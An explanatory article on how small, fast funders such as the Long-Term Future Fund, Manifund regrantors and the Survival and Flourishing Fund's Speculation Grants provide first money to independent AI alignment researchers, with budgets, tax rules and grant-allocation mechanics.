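# Regranting and small grants as first funding for independent AI alignment organizations

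## What a first grant does for a new alignment group

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, but independent researchers and small nonprofits also do some, mostly on donated money. Since 2017, many of them have started with money from a handful of small funders that decide quickly. A seed grant is the first outside money a researcher or new organization receives, and in this field it is usually between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand dollars.

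Many of these grants came through four funders. The Long-Term Future Fund, which opened in 2017 and closed in 2026, accepted applications from anyone, and part-time experts judged them. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one person can approve a fast "Speculation Grant" from an individual budget before a panel judges the applicant. Lightspeed Grants ran a single round in 2023, after another funder, the Future Fund, collapsed. Manifund, a charity with a public website for funding proposals, has given budgets to named experts since 2023, and they explain their choices publicly.

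Manifund uses regranting, in which a donor's money goes into several budgets and the holder of each budget, the regrantor, chooses the grants. Most regrantors are working researchers or organizers who do this part-time. Manifund took the idea from the Future Fund's regrants, Speculation Grants and Fast Grants, a program that paid for COVID-19 research at very short notice in 2020. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that any one grantmaker can see only the opportunities within their personal network, so many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Manifund was raising money when it wrote this, but the point about networks is plausible, and it matters most for unknown applicants.

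### What the first year costs

Companies and universities provide their researchers with a salary and computers, but independent researchers have to find both. OpenAI conceded in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that work requiring frontier models and a lot of computing is often difficult for outsiders. A first grant therefore mostly pays for researchers' time.

The cost of that time varies widely. In 2017, alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Funding for alignment research* offered independent researchers $10,000 a month from a pot of about $120,000, enough for one person for one year. Manifund's regrants in 2023 were smaller. A $7,200 regrant let Rob Long, who studies AI consciousness, spend five weeks on research instead of job applications. A $25,000 regrant paid Joseph Bloom, who studies the inner workings of AI models, for six months of work, at roughly $4,000 a month.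 *I'm leaving AI alignment*, by a researcher whom Christiano had funded for nine months, describes a four-year attempt at the career and names funding as the main requirement "because it enables everything else".

A new nonprofit needs the same things for more people, and it also needs to be set up as a legal entity. *How to start a 501(c)3 nonprofit as quickly as possible*, by Good Structures, covers incorporation in a state, a board, a bank account, payroll, insurance, bookkeeping, and a federal application with a $600 fee. *The Nonprofit Lifecycle, from Idea to Operating* estimates that lawyers add $3,000 to $6,000. Computing can be a large expense even where salaries are not. When Ethan Perez was supervising four alignment projects with eleven full-time collaborators, the Manifund request, *4 different projects*, was for computing money.

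The budget below is for an imaginary nonprofit with one founder. Pay is between the 2017 and 2023 rates, and the amounts for computing, payroll taxes and insurance are guesses.

| Item | Basis | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's pay | $6,000 a month | $72,000 |
| Payroll taxes and insurance | Guess | $8,000 |
| Computing | Guess | $10,000 |
| Legal setup | $600 fee and $4,000 for a lawyer | $4,600 |
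| **Total** | | **$94,600** |

A grant of $25,000 would keep this organization going for about three months, which can be enough to produce a first result and show it to a larger donor. EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the home of the Long-Term Future Fund, considers a first $25,000 "often the difference between a pilot running or not". The fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. Manifund's grants are smaller, averaging about $15,000; its *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants totaling $5.1 million.

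### Why large funders leave these grants unmade

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that for most of its history the organization worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving says it is limited by staff time rather than money.

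Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimated that a new grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI teams would likely move more than $30 million in the first year. Over 250 working days, that is $120,000 a day. At that pace, a grantmaker would have less than two hours to complete a $25,000 grant.

Small grants do not take funders proportionally less work than large ones. *Are your grants costing more than they're worth?*, from SmartyGrants, describes a study of grants in general which found that funders' costs often depend on the number of grants rather than their size, and average nearly $6,000 per grant. That would be about a quarter of a $25,000 grant and well under one percent of a $1 million grant. Grants to new groups may cost more than average to administer. *The Costs of Making Grants*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, argues that a foundation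 needs more staff hours to investigate proposals and monitor results when it moves away from mainstream organizations.

New groups are hard to evaluate partly because there is so little to investigate. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes a willingness to back unproven approaches, but also a search for people with strong track records, because "past performance predicts future results". A first-time founder may have only a good idea, two references and an unfinished paper. Someone who has worked with the founder knows more than an application can show, but seldom works at a foundation.

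The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that small grants usually need a quick response and cannot wait until the next board meeting. Long inquiries also use up applicants' time. An older Open Philanthropy *Grant investigation policy* allowed the funder to compensate applicants it turned down, generally with up to $2,500 for their first two to ten hours of work. Neuronpedia, now a widely used tool for studying the insides of AI models, got its first funding, also $2,500, from Manifund regrantors in 2023.

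Public programs can be even more formal. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), drew more than 800 applications to its first round. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff assessed every application and invited 101 full proposals, which went to expert reviewers and a moderation board, and 60 won funding. This process is a sensible way to compare hundreds of strangers, but a poor fit for someone whose savings run out next month. UK AISI also put the smallest grants of 2025 at £50,000, which is more than the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant.

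Coefficient Giving has no fixed rule against small or fast grants. It recently approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. In November 2024, under its old name, it gave Arb Research $5,000 for a survey of AI safety work, as recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research — Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*. But that survey had begun with an $8,000 regrant from Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *Why self-fund your regranting*, Manifund credits a public mention of that regrant with bringing in the larger funder. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving had closed one open call for proposals so that staff could work on creating new organizations. Small grants lose out mainly because staff could spend the same hours on very large ones.

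### How the money reaches a researcher

Tax law adds another obstacle. Most of the donors are American, and American rules favor gifts to a 501(c)(3), a corporation whose federal status exempts it from income tax and lets its donors deduct their gifts. Good Structures estimates that getting this status normally takes 8 to 10 months. A founder can sometimes cut the wait to about 30 days by showing the IRS that a donor will withdraw an offer unless the status arrives by a certain date. Ideally, that offer covers 10 to 50 percent of the first year's budget, so the faster process is mainly available to founders who already have a funder.

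Most new projects therefore borrow another charity's status. The money moves like this:

1. A donor gives to an existing charity and takes the tax deduction. Often the gift goes into a donor-advised fund, an account that the charity owns and controls while the donor keeps the right to advise on its use.
2. The donor, or a grantmaker acting for the donor, recommends a grant. The charity checks the recommendation and makes the final decision.
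3. If the project has 501(c)(3) status, the charity pays it directly. If not, the charity pays a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives money for the project and answers for its use.
4. The fiscal sponsor pays the project's salaries and expenses, provides contracts, files returns and checks that the spending stays charitable.

Convergence Analysis (*Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*) and Ashgro (*We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*) both offer fiscal sponsorship to outside teams. Holdings' *How to Start a Nonprofit* gives the usual fee as 5 to 10 percent of the money received. On the budget above, a sponsor would cost about as much in the first year as the legal setup it replaces, or somewhat more, but it would save months.

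Grantmakers in this field often say they "recommend" grants because of the second step, in which the organization that holds the money reviews their choices. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019), the managers' choices still had to pass checks at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Manifund likewise reviews its regrantors' proposals before it pays. Open Philanthropy told applicants in its policy that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which held the advised fund, had the final say on some payments.

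Individuals are the hardest recipients to fund. Under the U.S. Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), a charity that pays a person directly out of a donor-advised fund owes a tax of 20 percent of the payment. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, private foundations may make grants to individuals for study and similar purposes, but only through an objective selection procedure that the IRS has approved in advance. Such a procedure is poorly suited to a grantmaker who has just met a promising researcher and wants to cover their living costs within days.

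A foundation or donor-advised fund can pay a company, or a group that doesn't yet have charitable status, for charitable work if the funder takes on "expenditure responsibility". According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the funder must make an inquiry beforehand, get a signed promise from the grantee to repay misspent money, and collect regular reports, and a foundation must also report to the government. In Good Structures' experience, many donor-advised funds refuse to do this. For sums of six figures and up, Manifund prefers that donors lend to companies or invest in them.

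A charity that gathers donations and pays individuals itself takes over this burden from the donor. The Long-Term Future Fund's departing head wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many of the most exciting grants, including some to individuals and for-profits, took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the host charity. The charity also cannot simply pass on a donor's money. When a private foundation's money goes through another organization to an individual, the IRS disregards the foundation's role only if the foundation did not pick the individual and the intermediary really made the choice.

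### What a fast funder gives up

The small funders accept that many of their grants will achieve little. The usual justification is hits-based giving, under which most grants may achieve little because a few large successes are expected to make up for them. When Open Philanthropy first described the idea in 2016, it was open to work with more than a 90 percent chance of failure, provided the expected value was high enough. It later gave an example of two ways to spend $1 million that have the same expected value, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a one-in-ten chance of preventing 5,000.

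The arithmetic's treatment of failure as zero is disputable. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* includes the objection that a failed company is generally not worth less than zero to its shareholders, whereas a failed grant can leave the world worse off, for instance by funding a dangerous experiment or intensifying competition between AI labs. If that is right, a fund has to count the harm from its failures as well as its successes when it evaluates itself.

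A grant's counterfactual effect is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it, so a funder can't claim every success it partly paid for. In 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus, an alignment research group, the $143,000 it started on. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Jesse Richardson, 2025) stresses that they were its first funders, though not its biggest. The same program gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, but Apollo already had $2 million from other funders, and Manifund considers that grant less exciting. Even for Timaeus the effect is uncertain, since another donor might have stepped in a few months later.

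These funders offer speed. A regrantor can decide alone, and Manifund (2025) promises that when necessary the money can arrive within a week, before the researcher takes another job. But a funder that moves this fast knows less when it pays, because often no second expert has looked at the plan and a new group has little history to check. The funder also has less control afterwards. A foundation that pays year by year can withhold the next installment, but a funder that has already sent $25,000 for a three-month pilot cannot. Monitoring every pilot closely would use up the savings that made such small grants affordable. The case for these funders depends on how many good groups would have started late or never without them, and on how much waste or harm they funded because so few people were checking.

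## The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026: open applications judged by part-time experts

When the Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017, few other funders made grants in AI safety, and even fewer would fund individuals. The fund stayed small for several years. In a public question session, it listed a team of five volunteers: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. Bergal became chair in February 2021 and wrote a frank account when she decided to leave, *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). According to that account, the fund held three rounds a year in 2019 and 2020, and in each round it received about 50 applications and gave away about $450,000.

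Fixed rounds suited volunteers, who could plan around a few busy weeks, but a researcher who missed a deadline might wait four months for the next one. In 2021 the fund switched to rolling applications. Bergal, who had pushed for the change, thinks it greatly increased the fund's impact, because other funders either kept to fixed rounds or paid for a narrower range of work. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), a report on 18 grants worth $982,469, announced the switch and a new option for grantees to opt out of public reports.

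The fund then grew quickly. It received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. It made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020, and 263 worth about $9.1 million between March 2022 and March 2023. EA Funds counts nearly $35 million in grants since 2017, half of which went out in the 27 months from January 2022 to March 2024.

### From application to payment

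By 2023 an application went through roughly these steps:

1. The applicant filled in an open form, with a plan and a budget.
2. The fund turned down clearly unsuitable applications without a full evaluation, which is called a desk rejection. The chair assigned each of the others to one manager, the principal investigator.
3. The principal investigator weighed the project's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, often after interviewing the applicant or calling references, and scored it from -5 to +5.
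4. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average was above its funding bar, the lowest expected value at which it would still pay.
5. The investigator adjusted the budget, and the chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed the amount.
6. The host charity made its checks and paid the grantee or a fiscal sponsor.
7. The fund listed the grant in a public database or payout report, unless the grantee objected.

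Averaging scores favors projects that one manager rates very highly. With the bar at 2.9, scores of 5, 2 and 2 would win a grant, while three scores of 2.5 would not. The managers wanted this effect. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a general policy of leaning toward a grant when one manager is very excited and the others are neutral, on the theory that this finds more highly successful projects than consensus does. Its example is a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for people entering AI safety. The lead investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers doubted that it met the bar, and some worried that the group was working on too many projects at once. The managers voted to approve it.

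Most applications never got that much discussion. By 2023, one manager usually evaluated each application alone, with the chair as a second reader. Bergal wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

As a rule of thumb, the managers usually aimed to pay a newcomer about 70 percent of what similar work would earn in industry. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that many grantees could get jobs at large technology companies, and that some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI lab. Much lower stipends would drive them away, but full industry pay would use up the fund faster and attract people who mainly wanted money without much supervision. A stipend also had to cover what an employer normally provides, such as health insurance and an office.

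How strong an application had to be depended on how much the Long-Term Future Fund received in donations. In August 2023 two of its managers, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, published invented but representative examples to show donors which grants the fund would add at each level of funding. A selection follows.

| Money for six months | Funding bar | A grant that this budget would add |
|---|---|---|
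| $100,000 | Well above 2.9 | A year for a highly recommended computer science PhD to study how advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD whose earlier grant had produced little ($85,000) |
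| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Travel for a PhD student to present a paper that the managers thought unimportant ($2,000) |

Zhang also described a common borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a leading university who showed some signs of ability and interest but whose research proposal did not convince the managers. The median application of this kind would have just passed the bar of 2.0 that applied until November 2022 and just missed the bar of 2.5 that followed. So when money ran short, people without a track record, for whom a seed grant matters most, were among the first to be turned down.

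### Three researchers and a few new organizations

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, studies natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds tend to use the same basic concepts. If they do, it may be easier to understand what an AI system is thinking about. In late 2021 Evan Hubinger, then one of the fund's managers, recommended $50,000 for six months of general research. In the report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*, Hubinger explained that Wentworth's earlier work had been consistently impressive. A private donor paid because the managers believed that such an open-ended grant might include work that a charity could not fund. In September 2022 the fund itself awarded Wentworth $180,000 for a year. Zhang and colleagues list a further $200,000 for a year from January 2024, partly to test the theory by building products with it. Wentworth's monthly funding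 had doubled in a little over two years, from about $8,300 to about $16,700.

Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham received smaller sums. Smith got $40,000 in January 2022 to build language-model tools for alignment researchers, and another $40,000 that September for six months on shard theory, an account of how training gives an AI system its values. Cunningham got $20,000 in October 2022 for six months of research on steganography (hiding messages) in AI models. Both then turned to sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so researchers can begin to see what the model represents. In October 2023 the fund paid Smith another $40,000 and Cunningham $35,923 to continue this work.

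None of the 2022 grants was for sparse autoencoders, so the managers had in effect chosen to fund two people, who later found a better topic. A large funder with a fixed research agenda might have missed them. It is harder to say how much the grants achieved. Zhang, who is not a specialist, considers the work on sparse autoencoders by independent researchers and by the AI company Anthropic among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field objected that Anthropic's version, published at around the same time, was much more valuable, because only Anthropic had provided enough evidence for others to build on. If so, the method would probably have spread without these grants, and they mainly affected people's careers. Zhang believes that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers whom the fund had supported.

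In February 2023, the fund awarded $50,000 for six months of research to Joseph Bloom, whom Manifund's regrantors also supported. Thomas Larsen, a guest manager at the fund, expected that without the grant Bloom would look for another funder and then for an engineering job at a safety organization. Larsen thought a job would generally be more productive than working alone and encouraged Bloom to apply for some. But these jobs were very competitive, and the grant would be most useful if nobody hired Bloom.

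The fund also helped start organizations. In 2021 it paid $177,000 of the $257,000 that the Centre for the Governance of AI needed to leave the University of Oxford and become an independent nonprofit. The budget covered three months of one organizer's salary, legal costs and the first two hires. In 2022 the fund gave $316,000 to MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Jessica Rumbelow, who had done research at MATS, got $195,000 in 2023 for the first year of Leap Laboratories, which set out to build tools for inspecting many kinds of AI model. Jeffrey Ladish got $98,000 the same year to start Palisade Research. The grant was meant to last six months, during which Palisade would build two or three demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities for policymakers, hire part-time help and apply for charitable status.

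### Why the judges kept their day jobs

Most fund managers had another job and worked for the fund for 3 to 10 hours a week, partly out of necessity and partly by design. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2026 closing announcement, Parikh, by then its head, explained that the fund had relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they wanted to fund: research, policy or running organizations. Parikh argued that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with that work and seldom know any area deeply without many years of experience, which makes it hard for them to back a promising idea that others overlook. Parikh added that they also find it harder to change direction, because they have made commitments to the people they fund.

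Habryka's grants to Alexander Turner are good evidence for this. Turner had received about $30,000 a year from the fund since 2020, at first for mathematical work on when AI systems would seek power. In 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for another year of research. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of most of this research, yet rated the grants among the fund's best in recent years. Turner kept finding more than Habryka had expected in an approach Habryka thought would be fruitless, and Habryka considered it especially important to reward work that proved a grantmaker partly wrong. To make that judgment, Habryka needed a view of the field and enough knowledge to notice when a result contradicted it, whereas a generalist would probably have had to rely on references.

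Sometimes the experts had to rely on references too, because the field is so specialized that a researcher with a few hours a week can judge only the work closest to their own. In 2023, Habryka recommended $100,000 to cover half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for two years. Kosoy works on a highly mathematical approach to alignment. Habryka had read little of the central work and had found nobody else who could explain it simply, so he based the decision mainly on recommendations and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions.

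Reliance on references favors applicants whom the managers' friends already know. In a reply to Bergal's *Reflections*, a former manager who had left the fund because of other commitments explained that they had chosen not to return because they were uneasy about moving money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". They wanted the fund to recruit more widely and to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. The fund's grants give the complaint some support, since it paid for MATS and then funded many MATS graduates, though an insider could also fairly call this a talent pipeline. Open applications let strangers seek funding, but they still had to convince someone who might know none of their referees.

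The theory did not describe the whole team, either. Bergal's main job, at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also involved grantmaking. Bergal doubted that people doing good research should take on extra duties at a fund, and admitted that this doubt had made it harder to persuade them to join. Other managers disagreed. Still, time that a leading researcher spends on a $10,000 application is taken from the research that makes their judgment valuable, which is not a problem for a full-time grantmaker.

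### Slow replies and late reports

Rolling applications made the shortage of time worse, because managers no longer had a quiet season between rounds and each application could bring its own deadline. In mid-2023 the fund had nine managers, five of them temporary guests, and received 90 applications a month. If each manager worked 3 to 10 hours a week, they had about one to four hours for each application. Nobody formally managed the managers, so Bergal found it hard to count on anyone, "chiefly and including me", to keep regular hours. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, more people applied as other funding disappeared, and at least one manager was overwhelmed with the aftermath.

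From January 2022 to April 2023 the median reply took 29 days. That is quick by the standards of large foundations, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited a very long time. Even a month is too long for someone who must answer a job offer within a week. Bergal apologized to applicants and accepted much of the blame. The application form had said that the fund "may or may not" reply in time to urgent requests. Bergal changed it to warn that the fund was short of capacity and to encourage these applicants to apply elsewhere as well.

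Public reporting also became slower and less detailed. The July 2021 report was already "substantially delayed", and the write-ups in the next one were shorter because the managers had more grants and too little time. Bergal then stopped requiring detailed reports and relied on a database of brief entries, hoping that individual managers would publish their reasoning anyway, but later thought it obvious that they wouldn't without encouragement. The report covering January 2022 to April 2023 includes a bank balance from July 2023, so donors waited about 18 months for a payout report on its earliest grants.

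Bergal defended the choice as a trade-off between informing the wider community and making more good grants. The managers later found that they could inform donors with less work by publishing lists of lightly fictionalized borderline cases, such as the Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary*. These lists help donors decide whether to give more, but they are less useful for checking whether a particular grant was sensible. A later section discusses an outside review that tried to check this for the fund's 2018 and 2019 grantees.

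### The 2023 shortage

The fund generally did not save money from one year to the next. Its managers felt that donors should decide when to give, and donors had complained about funds that were slow to spend. This policy worked while money was plentiful. Open Philanthropy, a large funder that rarely made small grants itself, supplied about 45 percent of the fund's money in 2022. At the end of that year, as money for the whole field shrank, the managers raised their standard for approving grants. They estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier in 2022.

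The fund spent about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, and on July 3 it had $992,870 in reserve, about one month's grants. The managers put on hold about 40 percent of the grants that were above the funding bar, starting with the lowest-rated. They also raised the bar again, to 2.9.

At the same time, the fund was trying to become more independent of Open Philanthropy. Instead of making another direct grant, Open Philanthropy agreed to give $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million. By September 13 the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match (Linch Zhang, 2023), and the worst of the funding shortage was over. EA Funds (2023) announced on December 21 that donors had used up the whole match. The published table lists eight grants from September 2023 and nineteen from October. By the spring of 2024 the bar for grants was back to about its early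 2023 level.

The payout reports from before, during and after the change show how much harder it had become to get a grant.

| Period | Grants | Paid | Accepted, excluding desk rejections | Left out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 34 | $2.1 million | 54% | 2 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.2 million | 50% | 52 ($1.41 million) |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.4 million | 24% | 13 ($529,819) |

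Including desk rejections, the acceptance rate fell from 37 percent in the middle period to 19 percent in the last. The higher bar is the most likely explanation, since applications rose only slightly, from 69 a month in 2022 to about 75 a month in the last period, and Zhang and Parikh thought their quality had improved. If so, some researchers missed out on funding because they applied in 2023 rather than 2022.

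### Grants without names

The last report omits 13 grants and lists another 25, worth $790,251, without the grantee's name. Together, the two groups make up 27 percent of the grants in that period and about a quarter of the money. The report for 2022 and early 2023 omits 52 grants and has dozens of anonymous entries. The original purpose of withholding details was to protect people with sensitive personal circumstances and, less often, to avoid revealing research that would be dangerous to publicize.

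Bergal believed that optional reporting had brought the fund better applicants, and still supported it on leaving. By 2024 Zhang had become a little more skeptical, suspecting that some grantees asked for anonymity only because having their funding made public can be a nuisance. Zhang wrote that this was understandable in each case but left everyone else less well informed. At least one other manager disagreed. A donor can still learn the amount of an anonymous grant and read a line about its purpose, but cannot find out whether the grantee was a friend of the manager who recommended it, or what the grantee did afterwards. An anonymous grantee received the largest grant in the published table for 2023 and 2024, $275,000 for a platform to study the insides of language models.

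## Speculation Grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund: one person decides and a panel judges later

The Long-Term Future Fund asked the same overworked managers to be both quick and careful. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one person approves a Speculation Grant quickly, and a panel considers the same applicant months later. The panel's opinion then raises or lowers the budget of the person who approved the grant.

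Nearly all the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. The fund organizes the evaluations and publishes recommendations, but Tallinn makes the final decisions. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $2.01 million for a round in late 2019. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.92 million for the 2025 round, about 17 times as much.

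### How the S-Process divides the money

The panel uses the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The panel's evaluators, called Recommenders, mostly have other careers. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), that year's panel included the blogger Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

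For each applicant, a Recommender draws a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curves slope downward because a group's first $50,000 might pay its founder, while its tenth $50,000 might only add to its savings. The funder draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing the value of each further dollar that each one allocates. Software then has the Recommenders take turns, and at each turn it allocates some money to the applicant for whom that Recommender's curves show the highest marginal value (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The Recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves until the last meeting, after which the funder can still adjust the amounts.

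Suppose Tallinn has $60,000 to give and trusts two Recommenders, Maya and Tom, equally, so each directs $30,000. The applicants are a theory group and a training course. The table shows how much they each think a dollar is worth in each successive $10,000 an applicant receives, where the best dollar in the round is worth 1.

| | First $10,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, theory group | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
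| Maya, training course | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Tom, theory group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom, training course | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Maya goes first and gives $10,000 to the theory group. Tom then gives $10,000 to the course. Maya valued the course's first $10,000 at 0.8, but Tom has already provided it, and Maya values the next $10,000 at only 0.4. Maya therefore uses the second turn to give the theory group another $10,000, valued at 0.6, and does the same on the third turn, at 0.3. Tom spends everything on the course, and each applicant ends up with $30,000.

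Tom thinks the theory group is worthless but cannot stop it from getting half the money. If the software had averaged the two sets of curves, the course would have received $40,000 and the theory group $20,000. That same split would result if Tallinn trusted Tom with $40,000 and Maya with $20,000. An applicant therefore needs one enthusiastic Recommender whom the funder trusts. The fund says that its recommendations do not represent the panel's average opinion.

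The 2025 round had twelve Recommenders: six in a main track and three each in tracks on fairness and freedom. They recommended $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, and all but $12,000 of it came from the three in the freedom track. At least two Recommenders publicly disowned a $667,000 recommendation to the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, but it stood. The fund had estimated that the freedom track's Recommenders would direct $2 million to $4 million, but the funder trusted them with $13.99 million. A simulated Recommender that averaged everyone's curves directed another $3.58 million, so consensus still had some influence.

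The quality of the curves depends on the judgment of the people who draw them. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), Zach, a first-time Recommender in the 2026 main track, describes a smart and experienced colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed them after Zach objected. Another panel member, possibly the same colleague, replied that the limit made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the criticism. Habryka uses a simpler rule in *Lightcone Commons* (2026), under which those who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets.

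### Money before the round

An S-Process round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a founder with two months' savings. In 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore gave about 20 volunteers a combined $4 million to grant sooner, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025 about 40 of these Speculators had about $20 million between them, which raised the average budget from about $200,000 to about $500,000.

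Tallinn or one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisers chooses the Speculators. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* names 18 of them, including Habryka, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organizations. The rest are anonymous. Each Speculator can approve a grant without the others' consent, though the fund expects them to tell one another.

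A decision can come within a week of the request, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund promises no deadline. A Speculator may also wait until two weeks after the round's application deadline to see who else has applied. In March 2026 the fund told applicants that most hear back within a few weeks to a month. A charity then usually gets its money within about 20 business days, but checks by the donor-advised fund can add one to three months. A typical applicant might therefore wait two months, which is much faster than the main round but no faster than the Long-Term Future Fund was for most of its applicants.

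Requesting a Speculation Grant also saves applicants no paperwork, because the request is a full application to the next round. An independent researcher needs a fiscal sponsor before applying. John Wentworth, for example, received a $200,000 Speculation Grant in 2025 through Habryka's nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure. The Long-Term Future Fund was easier to approach for someone with only an idea and no sponsor.

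The fund counts a Speculation Grant as an advance on the later award. If the grant is Y and the panel later recommends a total of Z, the applicant gets a further

max(0, Z − Y),

which means Z minus Y, or nothing if Y is larger. Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organizations, received $40,000 in advance in 2025. The panel recommended $74,000, so it was due another $34,000. The Secure AI Project, a policy group, received $520,000 in advance and a recommendation of $383,000. It got nothing more, but it did not have to return the difference.

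For most recipients, then, a Speculation Grant provides money earlier but doesn't increase the total. Of the 82 recipients in the 2025 table, 75 had a recommendation at least as large as their advance. The grant mainly got these 75 their funding a few months earlier and a place in the round. Earlier funding can decide whether a new group survives, but it probably matters much less to the RAND Corporation, a large research institute that received $490,000.

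### What happens to Alice's budget

The fund records each Speculation Grant as an "impact future", which later raises or lowers the Speculator's budget. In the fund's example, a Speculator named Alice starts with a $200,000 budget. The budget is an entry in a spreadsheet, and Alice never receives any of the money.

1. Alice recommends $50,000 for an organization called the Beta Institute. The fund pays, and her budget falls to $150,000.
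2. In the next round, the Recommenders draw their curves for the Beta Institute. If Alice is one of them, the software leaves out her opinions.
3. The software adds up the value of the first $50,000 given to the institute. It measures this in "first dollars", where the most valuable dollar in the round counts as $1 and every other dollar counts as less. In the example the total is $33,000.
4. Tallinn decides how much to put back into all the Speculators' budgets together. Dividing this sum by the total first-dollar value of all their grants gives a multiplier, here 3.
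5. Alice's budget rises by 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, to $249,000.

If the panel thinks the grant was worth nothing, step 5 adds nothing and Alice is left with $150,000. The table shows two other cases with the same multiplier.

| Panel's value for the $50,000 grant | Added to Alice's budget | New budget |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $150,000 |
| $16,667 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| $33,000 | $99,000 | $249,000 |
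| Nearly $50,000 | Nearly $150,000 | Nearly $300,000 |

Alice breaks even if the panel considers her dollars a third as valuable as the best dollar in the round. She could make three $50,000 grants and recover almost everything if the panel valued two at nothing but ranked the third among the best. This suits hits-based giving, but only while the multiplier is high. With a multiplier of 1, the $33,000 grant would leave her with $183,000, and no grant could increase her budget.

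Alice also competes with other Speculators. Suppose Tallinn puts back $3 million and the panel values all the grants at $1 million, which gives the multiplier of 3. If the others had chosen better and the total were $1.5 million, the multiplier would fall to 2, and the same grant to the Beta Institute would leave Alice with $216,000. The overall growth from $4 million to $20 million therefore reflects how much Tallinn wanted to expand the program and is weak evidence of how good the average grant was.

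### A reward for predicting the panel

The panel usually gives its opinion within a year, before most research projects have clearly succeeded or failed. Despite its name, an impact future rewards Alice for agreeing with later evaluators, whatever the project goes on to achieve. The fund does not generally track grantees after a grant, so it has no routine way to correct her budget later.

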